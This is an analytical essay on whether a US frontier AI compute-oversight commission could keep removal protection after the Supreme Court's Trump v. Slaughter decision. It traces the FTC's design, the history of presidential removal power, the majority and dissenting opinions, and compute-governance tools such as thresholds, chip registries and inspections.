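# Independence of a US frontier AI commission after Trump v. Slaughter

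## What is an independent commission, and what would one do about AI computing power?

An independent commission is a federal agency run jointly by several members, who serve fixed terms and are partly insulated from the president's control. In the United States, such commissions oversee many areas, including securities markets, nuclear reactors, broadcasting and consumer protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) explains that an ordinary executive branch appointee serves for no set period and can usually be removed at will, meaning the president can dismiss that person at any time and for any reason. Congress traditionally gave many commissioners removal protection, which let the president dismiss them only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty.

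The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement for about ninety years. In 1935 it upheld removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck that protection down. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). By the time of the ruling, several people had proposed a new regulator for frontier AI (the most capable AI models) and for compute (the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run those models). Some of them wanted an independent commission.

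### The FTC as Congress built it

Congress created the FTC in 1914, when national markets were industrializing fast. It wanted an expert body to study those markets and enforce the law consistently across elections. According to Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress deliberately rejected direct presidential supervision. One paragraph of the U.S. Code, under *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, sets out most of the commission's design. The president nominates five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may hold another job. The president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

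Commissioners serve seven-year terms that end at different times. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, counted from 26 September 1914. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, so the expiry dates don't change. One term expires each year for five years, and then none expires for two years. A president who serves four years therefore fills between two and four of the five seats through expiry alone, and one who serves eight years fills all five. Staggering can delay a president's majority but doesn't prevent it.

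Later changes shifted the balance inside the agency. Since 1938, a commissioner whose term has ended stays on until a successor takes office. In 1950, President Truman's reorganization plan let the president, instead of the commissioners, choose the chair. It also put the chair in charge of appointing and supervising staff, distributing work and spending money, within policies that the full commission sets. President Kennedy's 1961 plan allowed the commission to delegate decisions to single members or to staff, but a majority less one can call any such decision back for review by the whole commission. When every seat is filled, that means two votes, and the party limit leaves at least two seats to people outside the largest party. Kennedy presented this safeguard as a way to keep the agency bipartisan.

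So the president had real influence over the FTC even when commissioners were hard to remove. Branch makes the same point about the original bargain, in which Congress kept its oversight, courts could review the agency's actions, and the president picked the members and the chair. But the president could not dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement.

### Independence as a bundle of features

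Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, describes independence as "a bundle of institutional features", one of which is removal protection. Jamison places agencies along a continuum according to how much political pressure those features absorb, rather than classing each agency as independent or not.

A table titled *Appendix A. Statutory Characteristics of Multi-Member Bodies with Fixed Terms* (2023), which draws on Jennifer Selin and David Lewis's sourcebook of federal agencies, tracks six statutory features. The three that concern members are an explicit removal clause, staggered terms and party balance. The other three are authority to go to court through the agency's own lawyers, fees that cover a large part of its costs, and power to issue rules without first sending them to the White House office that reviews regulations. Funding from fees reduces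 the influence of whoever controls the annual budget. The FTC has every feature except funding from fees. Only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity and gas markets, has all six.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission have no removal clause, but almost everybody has treated both as independent. The Congressional Research Service found a removal clause in the statutes of only 16 of the 33 collegial bodies with at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed member. Most of the regulatory commissions without a clause were protected by a shared understanding between presidents and Congress.

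Several of a commission's other features depend on the clause that protects members from removal. Without that clause, a fixed term may discourage a dismissal but cannot block one, and the appointee may remain under close presidential direction. Party balance offers even less protection. The FTC statute caps the largest party at three seats, but it does not require anyone to fill the other two, and it lets the remaining members exercise all the commission's powers while seats are empty. A president who can dismiss members at will can therefore remove the minority, nominate nobody, and stay within the cap. An agency keeps its own lawyers and its own income, but the people who direct them now know that they may lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision.

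Jamison thinks other safeguards, such as narrower mandates from Congress and stricter procedures, can make up for some of the loss. Branch is less hopeful, at least about agencies that apply vague standards to new technology, because their decisions depend so much on the commissioners' own judgment.

Jamison's argument for independence is economic. Governments are tempted to change the rules after firms have made investments they cannot undo, and firms that expect this invest less. A large data center is such an investment. The older argument is that independence provides expertise and continuity. Against both arguments, the Congressional Research Service acknowledges in *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) that the features that make policy more technical and less partisan may also make regulators less accountable to elected officials, including Congress.

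### Why compute is a point of control

Algorithms, training data and finished AI models are hard to regulate because they are files that people can copy. But training a frontier model also takes large numbers of specialized chips working together in data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes three properties that make this computing power, or compute, easier to regulate. Outsiders can detect it, because big training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power. Governments can deny people access to it through licensing and export controls on advanced chips. They can also count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs.

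Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator that could inspect these five companies could therefore monitor most of the world's AI compute.

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on counting computing operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

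These thresholds have two well-known weaknesses. First, they are fixed, while the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run crosses today will be one sixteenth of the largest run in two years, so someone has to keep raising it. Second, companies report their own figures. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has built an independent technical way to check those figures, or to catch a developer who stays under the threshold by splitting a run between sites or by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs).

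A commission could check, within limits, whether computing power is being used to train AI. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic to bill customers. Software trained on such data has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who disguises the work. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would be harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take about 4 more years before enough chips carried them. A commission that opened in 2027 would therefore depend on billing records, power meters and inspectors for most of its first members' terms.

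### Who holds the tool now

The federal government controls compute mainly through export licenses from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has widened its controls on advanced chips intermittently since October 2022. Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers remote access, where a customer rents chips abroad without taking delivery. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that covered chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based customers.

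BIS is about as far from an independent commission as a regulator can be. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is part of the White House. Policy at such an agency can also change quickly. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. Four months later, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. Critics of independence can call this an election having its effect, while defenders can point to the companies that had to plan data centers while the rules were changing.

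Export controls also leave a large gap. They govern where chips go and which foreign customers may use them, but an American company needs no export license to train a model for itself in an American data center. Oversight of such domestic computing would be new.

### Proposals for a dedicated AI regulator

Not many people have worked out who should do this job. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, knew of only "a few concrete proposals" for writing a US AI regulator into statute, and complained that most commentary neglects the design of the institution. (Thomas himself favors a new agency that would supervise an industry body.)

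As early as September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with "an independent oversight body". The one-page text from Blumenthal's office would give this body licensing and audit powers, but it leaves open how many people would lead it, for how long, and on what grounds a president could dismiss them. The only explicit safeguard for the body's staff is strict conflict-of-interest rules. These rules guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but not against pressure from the White House.

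A framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King went further on computing power. The framework, which Senator Reed's office (2024) published in April, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would notify the overseer before training and obtain a license before release. The senators did not commit to a structure for the overseer but listed four options: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

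When the group, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, it chose to put oversight in the Commerce Department. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary, according to Senator Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The most advanced data centers would have had to report their owner and location, and the under secretary would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. The office would have been an ordinary executive office, with a single head and no independence from the president.

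The fuller commission designs come from outside Congress. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes to take the government's AI safety institute out of the Commerce Department and put commissioners with staggered terms in charge of it. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one, the president would designate the chair, and fees from regulated companies could fund the work. ControlAI names the SEC as a model but does not ask for a removal clause. It concedes in a footnote that Congress might reasonably leave the institute in Commerce.

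ControlAI's compute rules are the strictest of the group. A developer would need a license to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a data center or cloud provider would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. The operating threshold is a thousandth of the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order, and a site running continuously at that speed would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to finish a 10^25 FLOP training run. Such a low threshold would make it harder to split a training run among small sites, but it would also cover many operators who could not train a frontier model on their own.

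Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a draft dated 15 April 2026, proposes the most insulated design, a Federal AI Safety Commission that would certify frontier models before release. It would have seven members, no more than four from one party, with staggered fourteen-year terms and the FTC's removal clause. The members would elect their own chair, and fees on developers would replace annual appropriations. If the terms were evenly staggered, a seat would open every two years and a president who served eight years would fill four of the seven, although Lumiere argues that terms this long would stop any single president from filling a majority. The design also depended on the courts upholding removal protection. Lumiere wrote that if they did not, only a constitutional amendment would suffice. The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* about eleven weeks after the draft's date.

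### The example commission

These plans differ too much, and leave too much open, for any of them to serve as a test of what the law now allows. An invented body works better. The example commission is an illustration only, neither a bill nor a recommendation. It has five members who serve staggered seven-year terms, like the FTC's. Whether Congress could also give them removal protection is the question to test, so the definition does not settle it. The commission has seven powers:

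1. It sets compute thresholds by rule, and so decides how much training compute brings a developer under the law and when that amount should change.
2. It licenses large training runs. A developer above the threshold must have permission before training starts, which is earlier than the license before release in the 2024 Senate framework.
3. It keeps a chip registry, a record of who holds advanced AI chips and where.
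4. It inspects data centers, to compare what companies report with their hardware, power use and billing records.
5. It fines firms and halts training after in-house hearings, in which the agency itself, before any court, decides whether a firm broke the rules.
6. It sues in court to enforce the law.
7. It reports to Congress on what it finds.

Rules, in-house hearings and lawsuits are also the FTC's main powers, and the Congressional Research Service identifies them as the powers the Court weighed in *Slaughter*. Compute oversight adds licensing, the registry and inspections. Reporting to Congress is the only item on the list that imposes nothing on a private company.

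## Why did the Supreme Court end removal protection for commissioners?

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials with the Senate's consent, but apart from impeachment it contains no rule for dismissing them, so lawyers have had to infer one. Article II vests "the executive Power" in a single president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, which suggests to some readers that he must control everyone who executes them. Article I lets Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, which suggests to others that Congress may set the terms on which officials serve. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with presidential control and three would have left the choice to Congress.

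### The debate of 1789

The argument over the president's removal power began in the First Congress, which was creating a Department of Foreign Affairs and had to decide how its head could be removed. *The Removal Question*, a 2025 history by Bamzai and Shane, two law professors who disagree about the lesson of that history, lists three main positions. Some members thought the Constitution gave the president full power to remove officers. Some thought he could remove them only as far as Congress allowed. Others thought the Senate, which had to approve appointments, had to approve removals too.

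The draft bill made the secretary "removable" by the president. James Madison and his allies first defended that wording, then helped strike it because later readers might conclude that Congress had granted the power and could take it back. The House replaced it with a clause about who would look after the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. The clause implied that the president had the power of removal but didn't state its source. The Senate split evenly, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie. Congress then passed similar clauses for the War and Treasury departments.

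So the president did not need the Senate's permission to dismiss a department head. But the bill did not limit his reasons for dismissing one, and much of the historical argument in *Slaughter* is about whether the vote also ruled out such limits.

For decades Congress seldom restricted dismissals. The main exception was the Tenure of Office Act of 1867, which required the Senate's consent before the president could remove most officers. Congress passed it to stop President Andrew Johnson from replacing Lincoln's cabinet. Johnson removed his secretary of war anyway, the House impeached him, and the Senate fell one vote short of convicting him. Congress repealed the act in 1887. That same year it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads and protected its five members with the same removal clause that it gave the FTC in 1914.

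### From *Myers* to *Wilcox*

The Court's first major ruling on the president's removal power was *Myers v. United States* in 1926. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and Myers sued for back pay. The Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president who has to execute the laws through other people must be able to remove those he can no longer take responsibility for. That reasoning seemed to rule out any limit on removal, not just a Senate veto, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the decision went that far.

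Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court considered a limit on the president's reasons for removing a commissioner. William Humphrey, a Republican member of the FTC, had publicly called his own agency an instrument of oppression. President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, dismissed him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt.

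Justice George Sutherland distinguished a trade commissioner from a postmaster on the grounds that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". In his view, the FTC assisted Congress when it investigated an industry and reported back, and assisted a court when it advised on remedies in an antitrust case. When it charged companies with unfair competition and then judged the charges, it acted partly "quasi-legislatively", by filling in the details of a general law, and partly "quasi-judicially", by deciding cases somewhat as a court does. The president therefore had no claim to control the commissioners, he reasoned.

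The Court applied this reasoning to a second commission in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). Congress had created the commission to decide compensation claims from the Second World War. The statute had no removal clause, but the Court held that the president could not dismiss the commission's members at will. Bednar (2025) observes in *‘Slaughter’-ing Humphrey’s Executor* that *Wiener* made it possible to treat members of the Securities and Exchange Commission as protected, even though no removal clause covers them.

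By 1988 the Court no longer accepted Sutherland's reason for protecting commissioners from removal, though it left the protection in place. In 1976 it held that suing to enforce a law is a job for the executive branch, and in 1983 it classed agency rulemaking as executive even where it resembles lawmaking. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), seven justices, with one dissent, upheld removal protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated crimes by senior officials. They asked whether the limit kept the president from doing his constitutional job, rather than whether the office was "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". In a footnote they conceded that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

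Under Chief Justice John Roberts, the Court began striking down removal protections, starting with unusual ones. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause too. It held that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it did the same for the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Bednar reports that Justice Department lawyers then concluded that the president could also dismiss the head of the Social Security Administration at will.

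In these rulings, the Court made removal at will the default and recognized only two exceptions. One covered expert agencies led by several members, and the other covered certain inferior officers, meaning officials with narrow duties who work under a senior appointee. The Court also began to describe the exception for commissions more narrowly, as one for bodies without substantial executive power, a description that fits almost no modern regulator.

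*Trump v. Wilcox*, an unsigned two-page order of May 2025, showed that the Court was moving toward ending removal protection. President Trump had dismissed members of a board that handles labor disputes and a board that hears appeals from federal employees, and lower courts had reinstated them. The Court suspended the reinstatements without citing *Humphrey's Executor*. It said the government was likely to show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power", and that letting a dismissed official stay in office would do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out. It added that the Federal Reserve was different, although none of the dismissed officials worked there. Bednar reasonably inferred that the Court would not have needed to make an exception for the Federal Reserve if *Humphrey's Executor* had been secure.

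### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican members. He named a new chair on his first day. The outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In February the acting solicitor general told senators that the Justice Department would no longer defend certain removal protections for members of regulatory commissions and would urge the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* if necessary.

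In March the president dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct, but told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their dismissals.

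Bedoya later resigned, which ended his part of the case. Slaughter won in the district court, which barred officials from interfering with her work. On 2 September 2025 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that order, because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same statutory clause. Later that month the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish. It asked the parties whether the FTC's removal protection was constitutional, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and whether a court can prevent someone's removal from public office at all.

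The Court heard argument on 8 December 2025 and ruled on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, and by Justice Thomas except for the passage on what the ruling leaves open. Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The majority found the dismissal lawful, so it did not need to decide what a court could do about an unlawful one.

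### Roberts's argument

Roberts started from the decision in 1787 to have one president. Most states at the time had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a committee to head the national government, but the Convention rejected the idea. Alexander Hamilton defended that decision in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging ratification, arguing that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame.

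Roberts reasoned that all the executive power belongs to the president, who cannot exercise it alone, so other officials exercise it for him. If those officials could defy him and keep their jobs, they would be using his power against his wishes, and voters could no longer hold him responsible for what the government did. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will, even though no clause of the Constitution mentions this power.

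Roberts read the events of 1789 as proof that the founders understood this. Madison told the House that Congress had no right to "diminish or modify" the president's removal power, which preserved a "chain of dependence" from the lowest official to the president and from the president to the public. Early presidents from Washington to Jackson took the same view. Even Senator Daniel Webster, a fierce critic of Jackson's mass dismissals, called the power a settled point.

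In the precedents Roberts found a century of movement back toward *Myers*. He then went through what the FTC does, under about 80 statutes, and the Supreme Court classed three of its powers as executive:

- **Binding rules.** The FTC decides, for example, which business practices are "unfair or deceptive" and how websites must obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's data.
- **Investigations and in-house hearings.** It investigates companies and judges them itself, and it can put a company under an order, on pain of fines, before any court has heard the case.
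- **Lawsuits.** It sues in the name of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. One of its suits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

The example commission has all three kinds of power. Roberts also stated the general principle that an agency exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out a law against private parties.

Courts normally stand by their earlier decisions, a practice known as stare decisis, and weigh several factors before overruling one. Roberts thought every factor counted against *Humphrey's Executor*. In his view, the decision had used the word "quasi" to disguise ordinary law enforcement. It fitted badly with later cases, and the Court had relied on it to protect a commission only once, in *Wiener*. It was also hard to apply, because lower-court judges and lawyers disagreed about which agencies it protected.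 Some thought it covered every multimember agency, while others thought it covered only those with a balance between the parties, only those with a little executive power, or only those that matched the FTC of 1935.

Under Roberts's opinion, Congress may still create independent bodies that exercise no executive power. He declined to decide how the ruling applies to several other kinds of official. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

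### Sotomayor's dissent and the replies to it

No justice defended the 1935 claim that the FTC has no executive power. Sotomayor argued that Congress may put modest limits on the removal of some officials who have executive power, as long as the president can still perform his own constitutional duties.

She thought precedent alone should have decided the case, because *Humphrey's Executor* dealt with the same agency and the same statutory wording. The FTC's nature had not changed since then, as the original statute already let it investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. If Congress had later added powers that went too far, she argued, the Court could strike those down and leave the commissioners' protection in place. Roberts replied that she was keeping the result of *Humphrey's Executor* without its reasoning, which covered only agencies with no executive power. He is right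 about the 1935 opinion. But *Morrison* had supplied a different reason for removal protection and upheld it for a prosecutor, whose work was plainly executive. Roberts can answer that the prosecutor was an inferior officer, while Slaughter helped to run an agency.

Sotomayor also used Roberts's own opinion in *Seila Law* against him. In 2020 he had written, in a part of the opinion that Alito and Kavanaugh joined, that Congress could cure the defect in the consumer bureau by converting it into a multimember agency, which would have kept the bureau's powers to make rules, judge cases and sue. Six years later the same three justices held that a multimember agency with those powers could not have removal protection either. The majority never answers this point directly. It cites *Seila Law* for the remark that *Humphrey's Executor* was no "freestanding invitation" to limit the president, and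 it cites the pages that contain the suggested cure only on whether courts can cut out an invalid clause and keep the rest of a statute. The suggestion was not binding, but anyone designing a new regulator between 2020 and 2025 had good reason to take it seriously.

The two sides disagreed just as sharply about how much weight long practice should carry. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them, almost always without objection. Sotomayor argued that such long agreement between the political branches goes far toward settling an unclear constitutional question. Roberts pointed to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress had put nearly 300 of these vetoes into statutes over 50 years, and the Court still struck the device down in 1983. Sotomayor thought the comparison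 failed because the legislative veto broke explicit constitutional rules on how a bill becomes law, while no explicit rule governs removal. Her distinction holds unless one already accepts that the words "executive Power" contain such a rule.

The most concrete part of Sotomayor's dissent describes how Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House wrote the ruling into the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. That year Congress also reaffirmed removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, after witnesses assured it that the decision gave it the authority to do so. Dozens of agencies with similar protection followed. Sotomayor argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control them, and that the Court had now removed that condition while leaving the powers in place.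 Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this concern. Sotomayor added that companies and ordinary people had also arranged their affairs expecting that some decisions would not depend on political favor.

Roberts answered that Congress cannot gain a right to the president's power merely by holding it for a long time. He also denied that independence takes agencies out of politics, arguing that officials whom the president cannot dismiss tend to come under the influence of Congress instead. He supported this by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who dissented in Slaughter. He said the public's real interest was in knowing whom to blame and being able to vote that person out.

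The accountability argument has force, but it does not answer the concern about reliance. As Sotomayor pointed out, stare decisis exists to protect people who relied on a decision that later judges think is mistaken. Reliance matters only when judges think the old decision was wrong, so the error alone cannot be a reason to disregard it. Roberts needed to show that the constitutional error was serious enough to outweigh the disruption, and for that he depended on his reading of Article II.

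The record before 2025 favors Sotomayor's view that the old rule was workable. Disputes about multimember commissions rarely reached the Court in those ninety years, and she blamed the Court's own emergency orders for the recent confusion among lower courts. She predicted that the new rule would produce far more litigation, over administrative judges, junior officers and perhaps the civil service. Roberts replied only that he did not need to mark the boundary of the executive power because the FTC fell so clearly within it.

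Roberts pressed harder on the limits of Sotomayor's view. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that courts accept any "reasonable" limit on removal. Roberts wrote that this test would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing of the kind in nearly a century under *Humphrey's Executor*, and that courts could step in if a law stopped the president from doing his own job in war or foreign affairs.

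Shane had drawn a sharper distinction in his 2025 exchange with Bamzai. He argued that officials must be removable at will if they help with tasks that Article II itself gives to the president, such as diplomacy and military command, but need not be if they only carry out statutes. Bamzai doubted that modern departments divide so neatly, since the Treasury, for instance, also runs sanctions and pursues the financing of terrorism. Compute oversight would also be hard to classify, because a license for a domestic training run looks like ordinary regulation, while a chip registry would also serve export controls and national security.

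### The dispute over the founding

Historians have attacked the majority mainly on its account of the eighteenth century. Jed Shugerman, a law professor at Boston University whose research Sotomayor cites, sets out the case against Roberts in The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?*

One dispute is over what "executive Power" meant to the people who ratified the Constitution. Roberts took removal to be part of the ordinary meaning and quoted a 1780 note in which Thomas Jefferson called the power to appoint and remove inherent in the executive. Shugerman objects that the note is a fragment and that Roberts left out sentences in it that suggest the opposite. His own research found that the English Crown could not remove the holders of many high offices, including some heads of departments. Sotomayor concluded that the majority had given the president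 more power over officials than the kings whom the founders rejected. Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, who side with Roberts on removal and whose 2023 article he cites with approval, acknowledge that Parliament could override the usual rule of removal at pleasure. That supports a presumption that the executive may dismiss officials, which is weaker than a power that no legislature can limit.

Roberts also argued that whoever appoints an official may remove that official. The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials, so Sotomayor inferred that if removal follows appointment, the president should not control removal alone either. Hamilton had written in *The Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts suggested that "displace" may have meant "replace", and noted that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal among the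 president's powers.

As Shane says, Hamilton's later opinion cannot change what voters had read before they ratified the Constitution. Bamzai has a better answer, which is that Hamilton's sentence, taken literally, would require the Senate's consent to dismiss a secretary of state, and almost nobody now defends that. The sentence also implies that the Constitution itself gives the removal power to the president and Senate jointly, rather than leaving Congress to decide who holds it.

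Sotomayor and Roberts disagreed about what the 1789 vote against involving the Senate in removals implied. Sotomayor argued that the House debated whether the president needed the Senate's consent and never considered limits on his reasons for removing an officer. Roberts called the two questions "one and the same". He reasoned that if the president's removal power comes directly from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his pardon power. He could cite Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1807 that Congress had worded the 1789 law to show that the power was fixed in the Constitution and did not depend on later legislation.

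Sotomayor countered by quoting Prakash, generally an ally of the majority's view, who concluded in 2006 that the First Congress had not endorsed the idea that it lacked authority to modify the president's removal power. Shugerman goes further and says there was no decision at all. In an earlier article, he argued that the members could not agree on a constitutional theory and settled for ambiguous words so they could move on to other business. Bamzai stresses that Congress used the same approach for the Treasury, which suggests the principle was not confined to diplomacy and war. Shane replies that Congress gave Treasury officers much more detailed instructions and gave some of them independent duties like a judge's.

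Madison's speeches support Roberts. But it is harder to attribute Madison's theory to the whole Congress, because the bill's supporters dropped the one phrase that explicitly mentioned removal, and the Senate vote was tied. Madison also told the House that an officer such as the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work partly resembled a judge's, perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts replies that Madison went on to propose a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President".

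The early boards do not clearly support either side. In 1790 Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission to buy back government debt. Its members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president could not dismiss from those offices. Sotomayor called the commission at least semi-independent. Roberts answered that the president could still have removed the two from the commission, although there is no evidence that any president tried. The other three members were cabinet secretaries whom the president could dismiss at any time, so a majority always answered to him. Another board settled the states' debts from the Revolutionary War. Its statute gave members fixed terms but did not mention removal. Some recent scholars think that people at the time understood a fixed term to rule out early dismissal, which would mean those members were protected. Roberts inferred from the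 statute's silence that they had no protection from removal.

Shugerman also defends the much-mocked word "quasi-judicial". Lawyers used it long before 1935, and by the early nineteenth century courts applied it to specialist officials whose work resembled a judge's, so Sutherland did not invent the category. This history is weaker support for the FTC's removal protection, because the FTC also writes rules and brings lawsuits.

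Because the evidence is mixed, much depends on how judges should treat an unclear record. Bamzai argues that a constitutional provision has a meaning despite early disagreement about it, and that judges still have to decide which side was right. He believes that early Congresses passed some unconstitutional laws, including parts of the Alien and Sedition Acts. Sotomayor would leave unclear questions to Congress and the president, who can be voted out if they choose badly. After setting out the history and precedents, Roberts wrote that "this is not a close case", so he did not say how he would treat an unclear record.

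## Could any AI body still be shielded from dismissal by the president?

An AI commission that writes rules, grants licenses and fines companies can no longer have removal protection. But in Part III-B of his *Slaughter* opinion, Roberts set aside the Federal Reserve, offices that only gather information for Congress, and specialized courts. The three dissenters would have protected many more officials, so every justice except Thomas at least left open whether officials in these bodies can be protected. Transformer's commentary *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* concludes that "there is no such thing as an independent federal agency", which is broader than the ruling. The ruling doesn't apply to state commissions, because Article II governs only the federal executive.

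### The seven powers

Roberts's general test is whether an agency carries out a law against private parties. The answer is firm for the example commission's strongest powers but less certain for those that mainly collect information.

| Power of the example commission | Executive? | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting compute thresholds by rule | Yes | The Court classed the FTC's binding rules as executive | Very high |
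| Licensing large training runs | Yes | Each decision applies the law to a particular company | Very high |
| Keeping a chip registry | Probably, if the commission can compel reports | In 1976 the Court let a body chosen partly by Congress collect similar filings | Moderate |
| Inspecting data centers | Probably | The Court counted FTC investigations as executive, but together with in-house enforcement | Fairly high |
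| Fining firms and halting training after in-house hearings | Yes | The FTC's in-house orders are the same kind of power | Very high |
| Suing in court | Yes | The Court has said so since 1976 | Near certain |
| Reporting to Congress | No | A report does not bind any company | High |

Licensing easily meets Roberts's general test, though it is not among the three FTC powers he listed. A company that needs permission to train a model is under tighter control than one that only has to obey a rule. In his concurrence, Gorsuch counts the power to license broadcasters among the broad powers that independent agencies hold and the president can now effectively exercise.

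The registry is the hardest case to decide because of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission and let congressional leaders choose four of its six voting members. The Court held that a body chosen this way could not make binding rules or sue to enforce the law. But it could perform duties of an "investigative and informative nature", like those Congress gives its own committees. The commission's information duties included receiving the reports candidates had to file.

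Congress could design a chip registry along those lines. The statute would require owners of advanced chips to report them, a small office would receive and publish the reports, and the Justice Department would pursue owners who did not file. A constitutional problem would arise when the office had to settle unclear cases, such as whether a new processor counts as an advanced chip. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court called interpreting a law in order to implement it "the very essence of 'execution' of the law", and Roberts quoted the phrase in *Slaughter*.

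Protection from dismissal is harder to defend for a body that conducts inspections, because an inspector who can enter a data center over the owner's objection is using the government's power directly against a private party. Congressional committees also routinely investigate private companies, however, and the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether an agency that only investigates exercises executive power.

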